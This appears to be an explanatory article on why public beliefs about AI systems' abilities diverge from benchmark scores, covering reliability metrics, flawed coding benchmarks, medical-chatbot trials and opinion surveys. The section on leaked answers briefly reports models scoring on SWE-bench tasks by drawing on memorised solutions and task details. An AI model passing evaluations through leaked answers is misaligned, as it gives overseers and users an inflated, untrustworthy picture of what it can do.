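# Public perception and measured capability of AI systems: how each is formed and why they diverge

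## What is being compared when perception is set against measurement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and software, and interpret images. Most of them run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to generate replies. People form opinions about what these systems can do by using them, listening to others and following the news. Researchers rely more on tests, in which they give a system a set of tasks and publish a score. The two kinds of judgement often differ, sometimes because people are wrong or the test is poor, but quite often because people and researchers have judged different things.

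*Perceived capability* is what a person or group believes an AI system can do, or how well they believe it did. *Measured capability* is how often, or how well, a system succeeds on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. Researchers usually measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems.

The words "defined set of tasks" carry a lot of weight here. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". To test for that, an evaluator has to choose particular test items and decide what counts as success on each. Their example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the examiner shows him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, a perfect score is evidence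 about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A benchmark has the same weakness when its tasks differ from the ones people bring to the system. (Benchmarks have other flaws, which need separate treatment.)

The system tested can also differ from the one the public uses. Harding and Sharadin count only the core model as "the model" and treat hidden instructions, content filters and connected tools as conditions of the test, while the public uses the whole product. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that evaluators should therefore test the system as deployed. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to biomedical databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who had used only a model without the tools could honestly report that AI is bad at genomics.

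### Capability, reliability and usefulness

A system that can do a task may not do it every time, and one that does may still be little help to a particular person. *Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured it separately from capability, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models was given every question six times.

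Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of six runs. Those same runs can produce three different scores. The model's single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. If four of the six runs are drawn at random, at least one must be correct, because only one run was wrong, so the model scores 100% on what Kelly and colleagues call the capability ceiling. The chance that all four are correct, which measures consistency, is 5 in 15, or 33%.

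Under the study's strictest score, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one of the sixteen answers right in every family, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Modest differences between models also grew under this score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

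Reliability matters even more for *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly, to include whether an agent can predict when it is likely to fail and how much damage its failures do. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets the full score of 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. They also point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable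 working alone. People with different uses in mind could therefore judge the agent differently even if they all understood the 90% figure correctly.

How useful an AI system is depends partly on who uses it and how. Lin describes a 2024 randomized controlled trial that gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI wrote a synthesis of both views. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. A doctor in the first trial who judged GPT-4 by how little it helped would have underestimated what it could do alone.

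### What one success or one failure can show

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating, or knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

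Language models can do well on a test by using shortcuts that don't require the skill being tested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. One of its shortcuts was to accept any conclusion built from words in the first sentence. By that rule, "the doctor paid the lawyer" implies "the lawyer paid the doctor". A model that uses this rule can still score well if the test contains few sentence pairs like that one.

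Failures also need to be interpreted with caution, because, as Millière and Rathkopf note, a model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when allowed to generate more intermediate reasoning. Kelly and colleagues saw this on a large scale. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 97.5% with high reasoning effort and 55.1% with low effort. Small changes in a question mattered as well. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one of them and solved the other three on every run. Whether a user concluded that the model can count would therefore depend on which of the four they happened to ask.

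Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount models' successes and seldom to excuse their failures. That seems fair, though excuses need a limit, or no failure would ever count against any ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a reasonable one: an observer may still credit a model with an ability after a failure if something other than a lack of the ability better explains the failure. For someone who just needs the work done, though, performance matters more than competence the model doesn't show.

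### The perception gap and its sign

With beliefs and test results on the same scale, a subtraction gives the *perception gap*. For a group of people who each state the success rate they expect:

perception gap = mean believed success rate − measured success rate

The group overestimates the system when the gap is positive and underestimates it when the gap is negative. The sign depends heavily on the tasks and conditions used to measure the system's capability. Suppose a group expects an AI tool to succeed 85% of the time. All figures in this table are invented for illustration.

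| What the evaluator measures | Measured success | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|
| A general test | 70% | +15 points |
| The group's own tasks | 50% | +35 points |
| The tool in the hands of a specialist | 90% | −5 points |

The group's opinion is the same in every row. The headline "People overrate AI" would be true for the first two rows and false for the third, and the second row probably matters most to the group itself.

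Changing the scoring rule can turn an underestimate into an overestimate, even when the tasks stay the same. If people expected Gemini 4 Neon to have a 90% success rate on the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (again an invented expectation), they would underestimate it by 6.8 points on single tries, where it scored 96.8%, and overestimate it by 4.2 points on the strict score, which was 85.8%.

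Averages can also hide error. If half of a group expects a 100% success rate and the other half expects 40%, the mean estimate is 70%. If the measured rate is also 70%, the gap between the mean estimate and the measurement is zero, although every member is wrong by 30 points. A study that reports only this gap can therefore make people look much better informed than they are.

### When a good score and a bad impression are both accurate

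People encounter an AI system as a series of separate answers, and a long enough series will usually include a mistake. Suppose a system answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers 20 questions in a row correctly is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of people who ask 20 questions will get at least one wrong answer. Among people who ask 100 questions, about 95% will. Even at 99% accuracy, about 18% of people would get a wrong answer within their first 20 questions.

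A person who says "it got something wrong" and a laboratory that reports 97% accuracy can therefore both be right. Someone who sees one error in 20 answers has seen 95% accuracy, which is close to the measured figure. Their perception diverges from the measurement only if they come to believe that the system is wrong much more often, say, a third of the time. The 54% of people who see no errors in 20 answers could also misjudge the system, because nothing in their experience so far suggests that it makes mistakes.

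Treating errors as independent is a simplification. In Kelly and colleagues' results, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Errors of the first kind will be concentrated among users whose work keeps raising the same sort of question. In the extreme case, a system with 97% average accuracy could fail 3% of its users on every question and never fail the rest. Those 3% would have good reason to think it useless, and nobody else would see an error. The calculation also includes errors that users don't notice.

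### Uneven capability

*Uneven capability*, often called "jagged", means performing well on some tasks while failing at others that people find easier. Kelly and colleagues contrast the mistakes they found with gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

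In one comparison, the types of question that were hard for people were often easy for models. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and most accurate on questions about images, at 84%. Models showed the reverse pattern, scoring 98% on the first group and 83% on the second. Across 19 narrower types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean an exact reversal. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, but models almost always solved it. Counting objects was among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models.

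Only the order of the human and model scores is safe to compare, because the human scores cover 315 candidate questions and the model scores cover the 136 that survived quality checks. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one model had failed it and the failure would look absurd in such a capable system. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, but they do show that such failures persist in the best models available in late 2026. Other tests have shown larger gaps between people and models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles on which three people averaged 96.1%.

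An employer can usually assume that a person who solves hard logic puzzles can also count mugs. That assumption fails for these AI models, and one person may well underrate a system's logic while overrating its counting.

### Beliefs about capability, and feelings about AI

Most opinion polls on AI ask whether people like, trust or fear it, and the answers are poor evidence of what people think AI can do. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, asked how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today, and then how much AI involvement people wanted for the same tasks in their own jobs. 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research. Yet even on the tasks where people rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. People were still more willing to accept AI on tasks where they thought it more competent.

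Fear of AI can reflect a high opinion of its abilities. In the same survey, 64% worried about AI taking jobs, which makes more sense for someone who thinks AI is capable than for someone who thinks it is useless. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, but this reflects opinions of the companies rather than of AI's abilities.

A direct question about capability also does not produce a perception gap by itself. The 75% is a share of respondents, none of whom stated an expected success rate, so subtracting a benchmark score from it would be meaningless. When a survey asks what AI will be able to do by a given year, as in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the answers can be tested once that year arrives.

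Other kinds of evidence come closer to a direct comparison. In belief experiments, researchers show people some of an AI's answers and ask them to predict how it will do on further questions. Trials of work with and without AI let researchers compare users' estimates of how much it helped them with the measured effect. In blind ratings, judges don't know whether a person or an AI produced a piece of work, so they rate its quality separately from its maker's reputation. Researchers can also score experts' forecasts against what AI systems went on to do. Studies of news coverage and social networks instead measure the claims and examples that reach people before they have tried a system.

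## How far can the measurements themselves be trusted?

An estimate of the perception gap is only as accurate as the capability score it uses. To produce a score, evaluators choose a set of tasks, give them to an AI system with instructions and perhaps some tools, decide how many tries it gets, and grade the results. Each of these choices can make the score higher or lower than the performance people see when they use the system themselves.

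Researchers call a test *valid* when its score supports the conclusion they want to draw from it. The same score can support one conclusion and not another. A model that passes 80% of the tasks on a coding benchmark is probably better at coding than one that passes 60%, but a company can't infer that the higher-scoring model will fix 80% of the bugs in the company's own software.

### How a coding benchmark produces a score

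SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI systems write software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each task is based on a report of a bug or missing feature that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

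A program then grades the patch by running tests that the system hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. Others check that the rest of the software still works. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the original 2023 version of SWE-bench made AI systems look less capable than they were, because some tasks were hard or impossible to solve. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. Those 500 still cover only a small part of programming. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that most are simple bug fixes in well-known projects. A developer who wants a large new feature in private code could easily find an AI system less capable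 than its score suggests.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

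The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description, so a patch that solved the problem under any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three.

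These flaws affect 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, so 80.9% would be close to the maximum.

Some models had been trained on information about the tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call *contamination*. This can happen because the tasks and solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from notes on a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested models from three companies for contamination. When given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem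 and the fix, including line numbers.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and the score alone doesn't show how large either effect is. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. In one, the instructions showed one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

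If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. Engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests.

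The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR used 68% as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, which raised the models' scores, the automatic scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'.

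Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests, and anyone would count those as failures. Style matters less to someone who only needs a program to run once, so for that person the automatic score may be closer to the truth.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, so the result doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. The result still helps explain how AI tools could slow down experienced developers in an earlier METR trial even though the models behind them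 did well on benchmarks.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the automatic tests reject good work. METR checked a small sample of failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI found flaws in most of the tasks it audited. The difference is probably due to the choice of tasks, since OpenAI audited ones that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. As models improve, they stop failing the sound tasks, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. This means a benchmark that is quite accurate for weak models can be misleading for strong ones.

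Human graders are inconsistent too, as the 68% figure shows. On leaderboards where the public votes for the better of two answers, style can also affect the result.

### Instructions, answer formats and effort

Evaluators often require answers in a form that is easy to grade, and the form can change the answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, tested OpenAI's health feature on *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. It reported that the feature underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The system had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and couldn't ask questions first.

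Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested AI models on an asthma emergency and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct runs to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

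Exam formats do not always make AI look worse than it is. When the researchers ran the original study's 60 standard cases through six models, accuracy was slightly higher with the original exam-style prompt (81.8%) than when the models received a message in a patient's own style and answered freely (78.7%). On the four clearest emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of exam-style answers and 50% of free ones.

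Much of that 50% depends on how the graders read the answers. In every case the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such option, so the answer counted as C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of D. Many free-form answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain symptom appeared, but a test that ends after one message can't measure what the patient would have done next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so its true error rate remains uncertain, but their results show that a single test format is a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe or unsafe.

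Multiple-choice questions can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the correct answer is among the choices. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests medical consultation, found that most of the models' accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices.

Rankings can also show models at their best. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues ranked models at the highest reasoning effort they tested. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% on the strict measure at high effort and 8.0% with no reasoning. Someone who uses a model on a fast setting may therefore find that it performs much worse than it did in the rankings.

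Other conditions of that test worked against the models. They couldn't search the web or run code, although many AI products can do both. The test also counted refusals as failures. Without its refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have had a strict score of 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a measure of usefulness, since a refusal doesn't help the user, but it understates what the model can do.

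### How many tries count

When the same answers are scored in different ways, the scores tend to differ most for weaker models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Luna answered 74.8% of questions correctly on a single try. It got at least one right answer in 98.5% of families of similar questions, but its strict score was only 25.6%.

The five best models averaged 86% on the strict score, only about 11 points below their score on single tries. Most of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would pass the whole family 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. Its actual rate was 80.5%, so its mistakes were spread across families almost as widely as they would be by chance.

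The strict score has no human comparison, because each person answered a question only once. People answered 90.8% of the final benchmark's original questions correctly. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four such questions in a row right about 68% of the time, so 100% is the wrong human baseline for the models' 86%.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the number of tries. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11. A benchmark with only the hard version would have made the models look incapable of a task they could usually do. Fair questions are also difficult to write. After removing questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues still had to discard 115 of 251 families because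 of problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

### Paid work as a test

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance jobs instead of test questions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI, one of the two organisations that built the index, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The agent has to deliver the finished work, which human evaluators compare with what a paid professional produced. The score, called the automation rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

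*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Import AI (2026) reported that the top score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. On a set of 240 projects, those rates correspond to about 6, 39 and 99 successes. Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so two companies using recent models could have very different experiences.

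Part of the rise between October and July came from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The index's makers ran the newer models with "stronger agent scaffolding", according to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation*. The improvement is real for anyone who hires an agent to do a job, but it also suggests that 2.5% may have understated what the models of 2025 could do with better scaffolding.

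The index gives no credit for partial success. An animation that a client could repair in 20 minutes counts the same as a useless one, so a professional who uses AI for first drafts may get more from it than the score implies. On the other hand, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Many jobs include working out what the client wants, so a high score on finished briefs wouldn't show that AI can take over the whole job.

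Scores that rise this fast also go out of date quickly. When the index came out, United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks, which was accurate for the best agent then available, whose success rate was 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's success rate was 39 percentage points higher.

### The same model with a person at the keyboard

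Almost all of these tests leave out the user. One sign that this matters is that the doctors gained little from GPT-4, though it did well alone. A larger Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,298 members of the UK public descriptions of medical problems to deal with as though they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

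The researchers randomly assigned each person either to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website. The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models were already old when the results appeared in February 2026.

Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

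The conversations show where the correct answers went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The figures in the second row are, on average, about 26 percentage points lower than those in the first. People often left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

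At least another 34 points were lost between the second row and the third, when the right condition had come up but the participant didn't include it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct, which helps explain the loss. Participants had to pick the right one from a mostly wrong list without the medical knowledge to do it.

The difference between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, which favours long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. When choosing what to do, everyone gave exactly one answer, and the gap was about 12 points. That choice also matters more to a patient's safety.

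Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

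### Would newer models do better?

In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the trial. That is very likely true of the models themselves. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to 150 questions about breathing problems clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.1% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a system that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without any medical knowledge.

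Neither test required a patient to explain what was wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and the organised case that a typical test supplies the "preformulation gap". Closing this gap is a large part of a doctor's job. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking with the patient matched the final one in 66 cases.

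A model can know a great deal of medicine and still be weak at questioning a patient. In *MedRoundsQA*, AI models and resident doctors questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The models reached the right diagnosis 27% of the time on average, while the doctors did so 48% of the time and took fewer turns. The Oxford results are a reason to be careful with simulated patients, but both groups at least faced the same one.

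Systems built to ask the questions themselves may lose less information. In a 2026 study at a Boston clinic, 98 real patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety criteria they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises another study, in which patients who used a purpose-built symptom checker became less uncertain and made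 more appropriate use of healthcare.

The Oxford trial's figure of under 34.5% describes people using chatbots from 2024, and the 88.0% for ChatGPT-5.5 comes from a test without patients, so neither is a good estimate of how often someone with chest pain will work out what is wrong using a current chatbot. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show how much of the gap better models have closed.

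## What do the public and AI insiders say AI can do?

In August 2026 Sacher and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 people who work at Anthropic mostly the same questions. They listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, respondents had to judge only what was technically possible, not whether any company would use AI for the task.

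US adults and staff had similar views of what AI can do now but very different views of the future. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff.

Both groups could be wrong about the present even though they agree. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how often AI would succeed. One person may say yes because AI matched a professional once, and another because it usually does. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects, but to calculate a perception gap from it, a pollster would have to describe those projects to people and ask what share AI would complete successfully. Sacher and colleagues asked a different question, so their results can't show whether the public or the staff overrate today's systems.

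Anthropic's late 2025 survey gives a better idea of how opinions vary between tasks. Of the 14 workplace tasks it covered, research got the highest rating, with 75% of Americans saying AI was at least as good as humans. Service and support got the lowest, at 44%. The middle point of a five-point scale counted as "as good", and people who are unsure often choose the middle, so some of the 75% may not have had a firm opinion. But Anthropic kept people who answered "don't know" in the total, which lowers both figures. No single benchmark can check either rating, because "research" could mean anything from finding a phone number to designing an experiment.

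### Time saved and people's own jobs

The gap between the public and Anthropic's staff was also wide when the questions turned to their own work.

| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (of workers' time) | 75% |
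| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | over half |

The two groups do disagree about one aspect of today's AI, as the second row shows. They have similar views on which tasks it can do, but staff report saving much more time on the tasks that suit it. Both figures are the groups' own estimates, and neither group had to time its work.

A large speed-up on some tasks may have only a modest effect on a whole job. Suppose AI suits a fifth of someone's work and cuts the time it takes to a quarter. In a 40-hour week, eight hours of work would take two, which saves six hours, or 15% of the week. If AI suited four-fifths of the work, the same speed-up would save 24 hours. Two people who agree on how fast AI is at a given task can therefore disagree widely about how it will affect their jobs.

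Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to work out what each person's answers implied for growth. The model accounted for AI's abilities, the time it saves, how quickly businesses would adopt it, how independently it would work, and how easily people who lost their jobs would find new ones. Park reports that the median US adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, while the median staff member's implied 17.1%. An economy growing at those rates would double in about 13 years and four and a half years, respectively. Beliefs about time saved accounted for more of the difference than any other factor.

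The model calculated these growth rates from the respondents' answers, and the respondents might not recognise them as their own opinions. The US economy has usually grown by 2% or 3% a year in recent decades, so even the typical member of the public gave answers that imply far faster growth than usual. Many respondents would probably have given a much lower figure if asked directly to forecast growth.

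The averages of 28% and 75% are hard to compare because the two groups have different jobs. The US figure includes nurses, roofers and bus drivers, who do a lot of physical work, while Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers. A roofer and a programmer could have the same opinion of AI and still give very different answers about their own work. Comparing Anthropic's staff with people who do similar jobs at other companies would show how much of the gap comes from beliefs about AI.

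The nearest measurement is again the Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. That is already higher than the 28% that US workers expect for 2030, although the index covers only work that someone can do remotely and deliver as a finished product. For jobs made up of such work, 28% looks too low, and the staff's 75% doesn't look unreasonable given how fast the best score has risen. But the index measures the success rate on whole projects rather than a share of working time, and most jobs include tasks that it leaves out.

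### Who answered the survey

Morning Consult, a polling company, recruited the US adults from an online panel that people choose to join. It weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population on age, gender, race, education, region and household income. Even after weighting, the sample excludes adults who don't use the internet, and people who answer online surveys may know more about AI than others of the same age and education. If they do, the public as a whole may expect less of AI than the survey suggests.

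Some pollsters avoid part of this problem by using a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of waiting for them to sign up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of attitudes to AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used such a panel, with 1,320 respondents in its summer wave. A sample of that size gives less precise results than one of 10,980, but a larger sample does not correct a bias in who joins the panel.

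Uncertain respondents also complicate the comparison. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out when calculating that question's results. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. If 21% of the public had answered "don't know" to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who said yes would be a share of the remaining 79%, or about 31% of everyone asked. If all the undecided people had also said yes, the total would have been 52%. Both figures are far below the staff's 91%, so the treatment of "don't know" answers can't explain the gap.

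Half of the US adults answered about 2027 and the other half about 2030, so the 39% comes from only part of the sample. It had already risen by September, when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults and 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This was the largest change of any result. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic polled its own employees, who chose to work at a company that expects AI to become very powerful. Many of them stand to gain if it does. They also build the models and use them every day, so they may know things that the public doesn't. The survey can't show how much their answers reflect better information, wishful thinking or the views of colleagues. A similar poll at a company that uses AI heavily but doesn't sell it would help, because its staff would also have experience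 with AI but less of a stake in its success.

### What the "73% against 23%" figure measures

A better-known comparison appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI. It reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of US adults think AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. This gap is weak evidence that the public underestimates what AI can do, because the question was about AI's effect on jobs and the data are more than two years old.

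The figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. The Oxford trial tested people with GPT-4o in the same months. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the US, had written or presented work at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024, and said their work or research related to AI. It asked both groups whether AI's effects over the next 20 years would be positive.

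People can fear AI and still think highly of its abilities, so the public's pessimism about jobs is poor evidence that they think AI is weak. In the same comparison, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, against 39% of experts. Sacher and colleagues found that, within both of their groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

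The results for other subjects support this reading.

| Positive effect expected on | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

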